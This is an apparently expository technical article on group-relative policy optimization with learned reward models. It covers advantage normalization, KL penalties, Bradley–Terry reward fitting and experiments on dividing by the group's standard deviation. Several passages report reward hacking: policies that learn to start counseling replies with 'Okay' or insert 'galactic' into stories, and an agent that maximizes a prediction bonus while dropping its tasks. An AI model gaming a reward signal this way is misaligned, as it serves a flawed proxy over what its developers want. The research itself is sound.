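# Group-relative policy gradients trained on learned reward models

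## From a checker's verdict to a reward model's score

Group-relative policy gradient methods are reinforcement learning algorithms for training language models. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to the same prompt. Each response receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The best-known such method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Developers usually apply it to mathematics and programming, where a program called a verifier can check a response against a known answer or a set of tests and return 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

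Many tasks have no program that can check a response. Nobody can write a test that decides whether a short story is good or a counselor's reply is tactful. For these tasks, developers train a second network, the reward model, on human comparisons between responses and use its score as the reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) describe verifiable rewards as the current standard but argue that reward models remain valuable for open-ended work, because they can capture qualities that are hard to write down as a list of criteria. The GRPO formula accepts any scalar reward (*SCOPE-RL*, 2026), so replacing the checker with a reward model requires no change to the algorithm. The replacement still has considerable effects on training because of how the algorithm uses the scores.

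### The policy-gradient update

A language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x, by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens (words or pieces of words). Training should raise the average reward of the responses the policy samples. The trainer cannot differentiate a verdict, but it can differentiate the log-probability of a response that the policy has already written, and that is enough:

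gradient = average over sampled responses of (r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The last factor is the direction to move the model's parameters to make response y more probable. The first factor, the reward r minus a baseline b, sets how far to move them and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one.

Subtracting a baseline reduces noise in the update without changing its average direction. The probabilities of all responses sum to one, so making some more probable makes others less so, and the directions cancel when averaged over the policy's own samples. Suppose every score lies between 5.0 and 5.4. Without a baseline, each update strongly pushes up the probability of the sampled response, even the worst one, and it takes a huge number of samples to reveal the slightly stronger pushes for better responses.

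An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), takes its baseline from a value network, a further model that predicts the expected reward at each token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for dropping that network. It is typically about as large as the policy, and a reward model usually scores only the finished response, which makes it hard to train a value network that is accurate at every earlier token. GRPO uses the responses themselves instead. It samples a group of G responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

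A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

The result is the advantage of response i, which is assigned to every token in that response. With a verifier and a group of eight responses, the calculation is as follows.

| Correct responses out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each incorrect response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
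| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Standard implementations set the advantages to zero in this case, so the prompt affects the update only through any penalty term.

The group's mean includes the reward of the response being judged, so it is not an independent baseline. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this is harmless. Subtracting the group's mean is the same as subtracting the mean of the other responses and then multiplying by (G − 1)/G. That factor is 7/8 here, and a slightly larger learning rate cancels it. Bay and Yearick also prove that for 0/1 rewards, the whole update for a prompt equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average direction for the correct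 responses and the average direction for the incorrect ones. Other things equal, the policy therefore changes most when half the responses in the group are correct.

### Clipping and the KL penalty

Generating responses is expensive, so a trainer may take several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote those responses. GRPO therefore borrows a safeguard from PPO. For each token it computes the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that sampled it, and it maximizes

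min( ρ · A_i , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i ) − β · KL

averaged over the tokens of each response and then over the group. With ε at 0.2, a token in a well-scored response stops gaining once its probability stands 20% above the starting value. A token in a badly scored response stops losing at 20% below. Wolfe, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, explains the purpose of the minimum: it makes the clip work in one direction only, so that the objective ignores a change in probability when the change would improve it further and still counts one that makes it worse. In DeepSeekMath's own training run the clip had nothing to do, because the researchers made a single update per batch and the ratio was always 1.

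The second term, the KL penalty, penalizes the policy for diverging from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. For each token, GRPO takes the ratio q of the reference policy's probability to the current policy's and computes q − log q − 1. This is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If training has doubled a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, then q is 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.19. PPO implementations commonly subtract the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO puts it directly into the loss, which keeps it out of the advantage.

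The coefficient β sets how heavily divergence counts against reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact solution for a trainer that maximizes average reward minus β times the divergence, without rescaling rewards. The best policy is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r/β), where π_ref is the reference policy and r is the reward. In this solution, the size of a score gap matters as well as its sign. If one response scores a point higher than another and β is 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of producing the first rather than the second by e², or about 7.4. Real training only approximates this solution, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the problem further.

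### Fitting a reward model to preferences

A preference dataset consists of prompts, each with two responses and a label for the one that a person (or sometimes another model) preferred. The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with an added output that gives a single number. To get from comparisons to numbers, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

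P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each response's true score plus a random disturbance, and picks the response with the higher sum. If the disturbances are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the logistic function σ follows. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average over the dataset of −log σ of the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the scores tie, 0.31 when the preferred response leads by a point, and 1.31 when it trails by a point.

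The formula converts the gap between two scores into the probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred. A gap of 1 point means about a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 points about 95%. At a gap of 0.1, the chance is only 52.5%.

Training on comparisons does not give a reward model's scores a fixed zero. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss. Zeng and colleagues note that the preference data therefore do not determine a unique reward function unless someone fixes the score of one reference response. A score of 4.2 has no meaning on its own, and a developer cannot tell from the comparison data whether 4.2 on one prompt is better than 3.1 on another, because annotators compared responses only within prompts.

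Subtracting the group's mean removes this arbitrary constant, and in that respect group-relative training suits a reward model well. DeepSeekMath likewise notes that the method "aligns well with the comparative nature of rewards models". Dividing by the standard deviation is harder to justify on these grounds, because the size of a difference between Bradley–Terry scores carries information. After the division, a group whose scores differ by hundredths of a point produces advantages as large as one whose scores differ by whole points, so the division can amplify noise.

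It may also be impossible to represent human preferences with one number per response. Classical utility theory guarantees such a number only for preferences that obey certain axioms, and Nathan Lambert argues in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* that human feedback satisfies essentially none of them. Annotators' preferences drift during labeling and depend on framing. On complex material, annotators can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no assignment of scores can reproduce. Some of a reward model's error would therefore remain even with unlimited data.

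### GRPO began with a learned reward

Many accounts understandably present GRPO as an algorithm for verifiers. Wolfe recounts that it became popular mainly through reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. For R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek avoided neural reward models because it found them prone to exploitation in large-scale training.

A year earlier, though, *DeepSeekMath* had trained its policy against a learned reward model, which the researchers built on their own 7-billion-parameter base model. They used about 144,000 questions related to the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, sampled 64 responses per question, and set the KL coefficient to 0.04. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

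DeepSeekMath trained that reward model on labels produced by checking final answers, not on human preferences, following the method of Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Math-Shepherd*. A complete solution counts as correct if its final answer is correct. To label a single step, a language model finishes the solution from that point several times (eight, in their experiments), and the step counts as good if any of the attempts reaches the right answer. The network then learns to predict these labels with an ordinary classification loss. So GRPO's first reward was a learned imitation of a verifier. The network could make errors, but it estimated a property that a program could check. No program can check what a Bradley–Terry model estimates when it is fitted to readers' opinions of stories, so DeepSeekMath's gains are weak evidence about how GRPO behaves with such a model.

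### What changes when the score replaces the verdict

Ties almost disappear when a reward model's score replaces a checker's verdict. They are common with 0/1 rewards. For example, a policy that solves a problem 95% of the time will get all eight attempts right, or all eight wrong, in about two groups out of three. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous in this way on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) reports a similar 47.5% for groups of eight in actual training of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and 31% for groups of 32. So much sampling is wasted on unanimous groups that *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards them and keeps sampling until the batch contains only prompts with mixed results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, presents a reward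 with a range of values as the complementary remedy, since it makes unanimous groups rarer.

Even a coarse range of rewards is enough to make tied groups rare. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* fits a statistical model to its data in which the share of tied groups falls almost to zero when the reward counts how many of ten criteria a response meets. A reward model's scores are much finer than that, so two different responses will practically never receive the same score. Almost every group will therefore contain both higher and lower scores, and almost every prompt will contribute to the update.

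Variation in a group's scores is useful when the responses differ in quality. With a verifier, a nonzero standard deviation means that at least one response passed and at least one failed, but a reward model also produces one for eight responses that any reader would call equally good. DAPO's filter, which drops groups whose rewards are all identical, therefore removes nothing when applied to reward-model scores.

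Verifiers and reward models also make different errors. A verifier that compares strings can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, and *Math-Shepherd* acknowledges that a solution can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. A reward model inherits the errors in its labels and adds its own. Even careful labeling can leave many errors. *DeepSeekMath* reports that roughly 20% of the annotations are incorrect in PRM800K, a dataset of solution steps graded by trained annotators.

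Some of a reward model's errors have no pattern. These slow training, but over many groups they don't push the policy in any particular direction. Systematic errors add up. If a reward model scores every reply with a certain opening 0.3 points too high, then in any group where only some replies have that opening, those replies get a higher advantage than they should. Sampling larger groups only makes the policy learn the error more reliably.

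Baldo and colleagues observed this with a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The share of counseling replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With a different reward model, for fiction, nearly all of the policy's stories contained "galactic" by the end of training, regardless of the prompt. A single "Okay" is harmless, and a psychologist comparing two replies might reasonably prefer the one that has it. The problem becomes visible only when the policy has generalized the preference to most of its output. Baldo and colleagues subtracted the group's mean but did not divide by the standard deviation, so that division cannot have caused the problem.

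Checking answers with a learned network brings some of the same exposure into mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared rule-based checking with grading by small language models on mathematics problems with definite answers. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o independently judged the answers to 1,000 sampled training questions. The training reward diverged from GPT-4o's assessment after about 450 iterations with one fine-tuned grader, but stayed close to it with the rule-based verifier.

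Finally, a reward model is accurate mainly on text that resembles its training data, whereas a verifier applies the same test throughout training. The reward model learned from comparisons between responses that some earlier model wrote, and every successful update takes the policy further from that model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason for the KL penalty in training on human feedback, which keeps the policy near the region where the scores can be trusted. They drop the penalty because a rule-based verifier removes this concern.

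DeepSeekMath also tried an iterative version of GRPO that updates both the reward model and the reference policy as training proceeds. Each round trains the reward model further on the policy's new responses, mixed with 10% of the older data, and resets the reference policy to the current policy. Two rounds improved accuracy, with most of the gain in the first. The new labels were easy to produce because they came from checking answers. A preference model would need another round of human comparisons.

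The choice of reward also determines how many networks a developer must keep in memory. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists four for PPO with human feedback: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network. GRPO removes the value network, which leaves three when the reward model is learned. The reference policy is still needed for the KL penalty, because the reward model cannot be relied on far from its training data. If a verifier replaces the reward model and the KL penalty is dropped, only the policy remains.

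## Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives every prompt's scores the same spread. This per-group scaling discards the size of the gaps between scores, which the Bradley–Terry model converts into preference probabilities.

### The same advantages from very different scores

Suppose a reward model scores four responses to one prompt at 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03, and four responses to another prompt at 0, 1, 2 and 3.

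| | Close group | Wide group |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.03 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Mean | 2.015 | 1.5 |
| Scores minus mean | −0.015, −0.005, +0.005, +0.015 | −1.5, −0.5, +0.5, +1.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0112 | 1.12 |
| Advantages | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| Implied chance that a person prefers the top response to the bottom one | 50.7% | 95% |

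The reward gaps and the standard deviation are both a hundred times as large in the wide group as in the close group, so the division gives both groups the same advantages. In the close group, the top response would beat the bottom one only slightly more than half the time. GRPO still reinforces it as strongly as the top response in the wide group, which would beat the bottom one 95% of the time. Without the division, the top response would have an advantage of 0.015 in the close group and 1.5 in the wide group.

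Programs differ in how they compute the standard deviation, but the differences hardly matter here. The table divides the sum of squared deviations by G, the number of responses, but some programs divide by G − 1. The training code behind *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) divides by G − 1 and adds 10⁻⁶ to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Using G − 1 shrinks the advantages to ±1.16 and ±0.39 in both groups. The added constant has no noticeable effect because it is about ten thousand times smaller than even the close group's standard deviation.

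With a verifier's 0/1 rewards, the division makes much less difference. In a group of eight with mixed results, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.50. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that the scaling therefore stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant. That paper trains language models to recommend items, and one of its rewards is the share of people who named the recommended item. These shares can be very close together. If one list in a group contains an item that only one person out of 40 named, and the other lists contain no items that anyone named, the first list gets the same advantage as it would if all 40 had named its item.

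One 3-billion-parameter model became unstable when the researchers combined this fractional reward with per-group scaling. Its divergence from the reference policy rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A 2-billion-parameter model trained normally once they added a length control, and per-group scaling improved its results. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* therefore describes the amplification as a worst case. A reward model's scores are finer-grained than these fractions, so a group's standard deviation can get arbitrarily close to zero.

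### Noise in the scores

Magnifying a small gap would do little harm if the small gap were accurate. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, a study from Meta, set out the problem by splitting the score of response i into two parts:

r_i = f_i + ε_i

Here f is the response's true quality and ε is the reward model's error, with variance τ². If the errors are unrelated to quality, the scores for one prompt have variance Var(f) + τ², and the scaled advantage is approximately

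A_i = (f_i − mean f) / √(Var(f) + τ²) + (ε_i − mean ε) / √(Var(f) + τ²)

The left-hand term carries information about quality and the right-hand term carries none. The correlation between the advantage and true quality follows directly:

corr(A, f) = √( Var(f) / (Var(f) + τ²) )

This correlation is close to 1 when the differences in quality between responses are much larger than the reward model's errors, and it falls to 0 when the responses are all equally good. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the correlation, because it multiplies every advantage in the group by the same positive number. The division does harm when a batch combines several prompts, because it changes how much each prompt counts.

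An example batch has two prompts, and the reward model's error variance τ² is 0.04 on both. One prompt is to rephrase a sentence, and the responses are nearly equal in quality, with Var(f) = 0.01. The other is to write a short story, and the responses differ widely in quality, with Var(f) = 1. The table splits the average squared advantage into the part due to quality and the part due to noise.

| | Rephrasing | Story | Sum | Noise ÷ quality |
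|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of advantage with quality | 0.45 | 0.98 | | |
| With division: quality, noise | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.96, 0.04 | 1.16, 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Without division: quality, noise | 0.01, 0.04 | 1.00, 0.04 | 1.01, 0.08 | 0.08 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives each prompt an average squared advantage of exactly 1, so the rephrasing prompt supplies half the total, compared with about 5% without the division. Four fifths of that prompt's contribution is noise, and the division makes the ratio of noise to quality across the batch nine times higher. A lower learning rate doesn't change this ratio, because it shrinks the noise and the quality equally.

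The noise can also reverse the direction of an update. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often a response whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group's average receives an advantage of the correct sign. For independent, normally distributed errors, the probability is

Φ( √SNR / √(1 − 1/G) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is Var(f)/τ². For the story prompt the ratio is 25, and the sign is practically always correct. For the rephrasing prompt it is 0.25, and in a group of eight the sign is correct about 70% of the time. A group of 64 would not improve on that (the figure is 69%), because averaging over more responses makes the baseline more precise but leaves the error in the response's own score. These wrong signs occur with or without the division. What the division does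 is give them full weight.

### Are close scores really less reliable?

The two-prompt calculation assumes that the reward model's errors are the same size on both prompts. If the errors shrank in proportion to the differences between responses, every prompt would have the same signal-to-noise ratio and the division would do no harm. Available measurements suggest that the errors do not shrink proportionally.

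*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compared learning from original scores with learning from evenly spaced scores in the same order. Even spacing enlarges the smallest gaps. It gave clearly higher accuracy when data were scarce, though more training data narrowed the difference. It helped most on pairs whose original scores were closest, because a moderate estimation error can reverse their order.

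Reward models also assign different scores to responses of equal quality. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers. The reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8.

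Standard benchmarks largely miss this weakness because they mostly test whether the reward model ranks a better response above a worse one. The best reward models agree with the annotated preferences 94% of the time on RewardBench, one such benchmark, and 84% on its successor. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that even a model with a perfect ranking score can have this weakness. If each error is smaller than half the step between two quality levels, the model never ranks a worse response above a better one, but it still gives different scores to responses on the same level. When all the responses in a group are equally good, per-group scaling turns these errors into advantages of ordinary size.

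Zheng and colleagues measured the errors of language models prompted to act as judges. They produced 55 variants of each of 60 travel plans by reordering, reformatting and paraphrasing the text without changing the plan. Each plan was meant to satisfy several people with conflicting wishes. For medium- and high-quality plans involving eight people, the scores had a variance of 1.10 across these variants, compared with 0.42 when a judge scored identical text repeatedly. One of the three judges, Gemini-3-Flash, returned the same score every time it scored identical text but still scored the variants differently.

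An ordinary reward model is deterministic in the same way. Its error appears when two texts that deserve the same score get different ones, not when it scores one text twice. The term "noise" is therefore slightly misleading, because a policy can learn an error that depends on the text. For example, if eight responses are equally good but the reward model overrates an opening phrase in four of them by 0.02 points, those four receive advantages of +1 and the others −1, the same as for a mathematics problem that the policy solves half the time. Without the division, the advantages would be +0.01 and −0.01. Policies can exploit such errors even without the division, as the "Okay" replies showed, but per-group scaling gives small errors far more influence.

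### A lower bound on the error of the gradient

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, express the same concern in terms of the gradient. Let g be the gradient for a prompt that training would obtain by averaging over infinitely many responses, and ĝ the estimate from K responses. With rewards divided by their standard deviation, the expected squared error satisfies

E‖ĝ − g‖² ≥ (1/K) · (σ²/RV) · E‖s‖²

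where σ² is the variance of the reward's noise, RV is the variance of the observed rewards across responses to that prompt, and s is ∇ log π(y | x), the direction that makes a response more probable. The proof is short. The noise in a response's reward multiplies that response's s, so noise alone contributes σ² · E‖s‖² to the squared error of each term. Division by the standard deviation reduces squared quantities by a factor of RV, and averaging over K independent responses reduces them by K. The remaining sources of error can only add to this, hence the inequality.

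RV is in the denominator, so the bound rises as the rewards get closer together. The rise is limited because the observed variance includes the noise and can never be smaller than σ². The ratio σ²/RV is the share of the variance that is noise. In the two-prompt example, it is 0.8 for the rephrasing prompt and 0.04 for the story prompt, so the minimum error is about 21 times higher for the rephrasing prompt if the responses' directions have similar magnitudes. Without the division, σ² replaces the ratio in the bound, and σ² is 0.04 for both prompts.

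Wang and colleagues derived this bound in a study of language-model agents, not of models trained on human preferences. The tasks included solving box-pushing puzzles, crossing a slippery frozen lake, answering mathematics questions, shopping on a simulated website and writing code. Rules or tests determined the rewards in all of them. The noise in the proof is randomness that remains after the response is fixed, such as a slip on the ice that sends the agent to the wrong square. A deterministic reward model has no such randomness, so the bound is zero when applied literally to its scores. The bound carries over only if one treats the model's errors as random draws that differ from response to response and are unrelated to the text's content. It does not measure the bias that systematic errors introduce.

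### The Meta experiment

To test the division with a learned reward model, Li and colleagues trained one policy with it and another without it. Both policies started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, and trained on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The policy wrote eight responses of up to 1,024 tokens to each prompt, and Athene-RM-8B, a Bradley–Terry reward model of about the same size, scored them. Each batch contained 32 prompts, the KL coefficient was 0.001, and training went through the prompts ten times.

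GPT-4o then judged the policies on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts and mainly measures how often the judge prefers the policy's response to GPT-4 Turbo's, after a correction for length. Arena-Hard v2.0 also compares responses with a baseline model's, and the researchers used its creative-writing prompts. A third benchmark, NoveltyBench, measured variety by counting how many responses to the same prompt differed in meaning.

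| | Before training | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | 31.9% | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| AlpacaEval, plain win rate | 32.6% | 57.0% | 61.2% |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 7.1% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| NoveltyBench, distinct responses | 5.28 | 2.08 | 2.28 |

Removing the division improved every measure. It added 3.8 points on AlpacaEval, compared with the 16.8 points that training with the division had already gained. Most of the loss of variety remained, so the division accounts for little of it. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the trainer no longer magnifying small score differences. The method they then proposed omits the division and also rewards responses for differing from one another.

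The result supports the noise argument, but not conclusively. The uncertainty ranges for Arena-Hard overlap slightly, because the score could be as high as 65.6% for the policy trained with the division and as low as 64.6% for the one trained without it. The researchers trained one model per method, so these ranges do not show how much results would vary between training runs. They also used only one reward model. A reward model with larger errors, or with errors concentrated on different prompts, could produce a larger effect or none. The judge was a language model, whose preferences may differ from human readers' preferences.

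Removing the division gave more weight to prompts with widely spread scores, as intended, but it also changed the average size of the advantages. Because the KL coefficient stayed the same, this changed the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty. A third policy, trained with advantages divided by a single standard deviation for the whole batch, would have helped to separate these effects.

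Li and colleagues found almost no difference on mathematics. They trained Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base, using a program that gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Averaged over four sets of competition problems, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt was 23.4% with the division and 23.5% without it. With 128 attempts per problem, it was 53.4% either way. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found something similar in a much smaller test on GSM8K, with a 1-billion-parameter model and 80 training steps. Removing both this division and GRPO's division by response length raised accuracy by 0.3 points in one run and 1.8 in another, which is no more than the variation between runs.

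Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to the absence of noise in a checker's rewards, which vary only because some answers are right and others wrong. A simpler explanation is that with eight responses and 0/1 rewards, the division can change the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.51, so removing it should make little difference even if the checker made mistakes. The mathematics result therefore shows that the division matters less for 0/1 rewards, but not that noise is the reason.

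### Other tests with finely graded rewards

Two studies isolate the effect of the division more cleanly, although neither uses a learned reward model. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained the language model GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events by giving probabilities. Its rewards were proper scoring rules, formulas under which a forecaster gets the highest average score by reporting the true probability. The study ran pairs of experiments that differed only in whether they divided by the group's standard deviation. With the division, the model's probabilities became too extreme and got progressively worse, although it picked the correct outcome about as often as before.

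For example, suppose an event has a 70% chance of occurring, the policy samples two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.8, and the reward is minus the squared error. The forecast of 0.8 scores 0.05 higher than the other if the event occurs and 0.15 lower if it doesn't. On average it scores 0.01 lower, so the reward correctly favors the honest forecast of 0.7. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the difference in size between these gaps, making the advantages +1 and −1 whatever the outcome. The forecast of 0.8 then gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, for an average advantage of +0.4, and training pushes the policy toward overconfidence.

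Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Completing the task earned 10 points, and a small bonus, with a coefficient of 0.1, rewarded the agent for improving its predictions of what it would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, their rewards differed almost entirely because of the bonus. Lowering the coefficient shrinks the bonus and its standard deviation by the same factor, so it doesn't change the advantages. With coefficients of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, the agent ended with a success rate of 1% or less. It predicted its surroundings almost perfectly but no longer did the tasks. When Wang removed only the division, the agent performed as well as one trained without the bonus. The same problem arises when a reward model scores a group of equally good responses, because minor quirks in the scores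 then determine the advantages.

Removing the division can also do harm. *GDPO* (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the correct format. Averaged over five runs, 76% of the outputs had the correct format with the division and none did without it. Accuracy was also slightly lower without the division. *RAGEN-2*, by Wang and colleagues, tested Dr. GRPO, a variant by Liu and colleagues that divides by neither the standard deviation nor the response length. It scored within a point of GRPO on three tasks, but its success rate on the frozen lake task was only 23%, against 71% for GRPO. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes, the comparison does not show which of them was responsible.

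Another reason for caution about dropping the division is that reward-model errors can be large. Skywork V1 gives the five correct Wimbledon answers scores of −1.3, −1.7, −8.2, −15.4 and −19.3. Without the division, their advantages would range from +7.9 to −10.1, and their average squared advantage would be about fifty times that of the story prompt, even though the answers are equally correct. Dividing by the standard deviation would at least limit this prompt to the same weight as any other. Dropping the division therefore protects training from errors on prompts with closely spaced scores, but exposes it to errors on prompts where the reward model gives equally good responses widely different scores.

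## Score spread, learning speed and the objective being optimized

Dropping the division by the group's standard deviation reduces the weight of noise on prompts with closely spaced scores, but also of real differences in quality. If a reward model gives every response to a prompt a score between 5.00 and 5.01, no response scores more than 0.01 above or below the group's mean, and the policy learns almost nothing from that prompt. Training with a reward model that does this on most prompts is slow, even if the model ranks every response correctly.

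### Accurate reward models can make training slow

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the usual objective in training on human feedback, which is the average reward minus a KL penalty, with no division. The paper distinguishes two properties of a reward model. Accuracy is the share of response pairs the model ranks correctly, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Reward variance is the variance of the model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt, or the square of the score spread, so it depends on how far apart the scores are.

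Their main theorem gives a minimum for the training time T that the policy needs to raise its average reward by a fixed amount:

T ≥ constant × V^(−1/3)

Here V is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. Dividing every score gap by 1,000 divides V by a million and multiplies the minimum time by 100. The bound holds for true quality as well as for the reward model's score. The proof starts from the fact that the gradient is small when all the likely responses have nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives are small, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins.

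A second theorem shows that a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a policy faster. It assumes the policy can adjust the probability of each response independently. Training can take arbitrarily long with a reward model that ranks all responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. A reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can still produce fast improvement if it gives one good response a score of 1 and all others a score near 0. The variance of the scores also depends on the policy. A reward model may give one policy's typical responses very different scores and another's nearly equal ones, so the best reward model for one policy can be a poor choice for another.

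### Experiments with Pythia and Llama models

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment as the measure of true quality. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy itself rather than from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts, which left every ranking correct. They put all the reward models on a common overall scale before comparing them.

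| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policies were trained with RLOO, which is similar to GRPO but subtracts the mean score of the other responses and does not divide by the standard deviation. The shrunken copy of ArmoRM raised true quality much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. Early in training, some of those less accurate models raised true quality more than ArmoRM itself did, but their gains leveled off sooner and sometimes reversed. Early on, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the score used for training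 and at 0.83 with the gain in true quality.

The link to true quality was weaker in other settings. The correlation was 0.41 with the smaller Pythia-1B, 0.26 with the same model after fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, and 0.39 when a different model replaced ArmoRM. Each figure rests on a few reward models, one of which the researchers had built to make learning slow. The experiments therefore support the claim that a small spread can slow training, but they don't show that spread is a reliable measure of a reward model's usefulness.

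Runs with four publicly available reward models show that accuracy still matters. Razin and colleagues repeated some of these runs with GRPO. Training a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on RM-Gemma-2B, the reward model with the highest variance, raised that reward model's score by 1.03, compared with 0.51 for the reward model with the lowest variance. But RM-Gemma-2B was also the least accurate of the four, and true quality rose by almost the same amount in both cases (0.28 and 0.29).

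### What per-group scaling restores

Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any positive factor that multiplies all the scores for a prompt, even if the factor differs from prompt to prompt. GRPO would therefore compute practically the same advantages from the shrunken copy of ArmoRM as from ArmoRM itself, and training with the copy would no longer be slow. This follows from the formula, but Razin and colleagues did not run GRPO with the copy.

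However, the copy's scores contain no error, because ArmoRM defines true quality in the experiment. An ordinary reward model may give close scores because the responses are about equally good, or because it fails to detect differences in their quality. In either case, much of the remaining variation is error. Dividing by the standard deviation restores the size of the update but doesn't increase the share of it that reflects quality, as the earlier noise calculation implies.

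Razin and colleagues raise a similar objection to multiplying all rewards by a constant. When the variance is low, a gradient estimated from a few samples may be mostly noise, which the multiplication also amplifies. Multiplying the rewards did not change their results in preliminary experiments. This may be partly because their optimizer, Adam, adapts its steps to the recent size of the gradient, which cancels most of the effect of a constant factor.

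Scaling also cannot help when the variance is low because good responses are rare. Suppose a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything except one excellent type of response, which the policy produces once in a thousand attempts. Fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain it. In the other groups, scaling can magnify only the small differences among ordinary responses.

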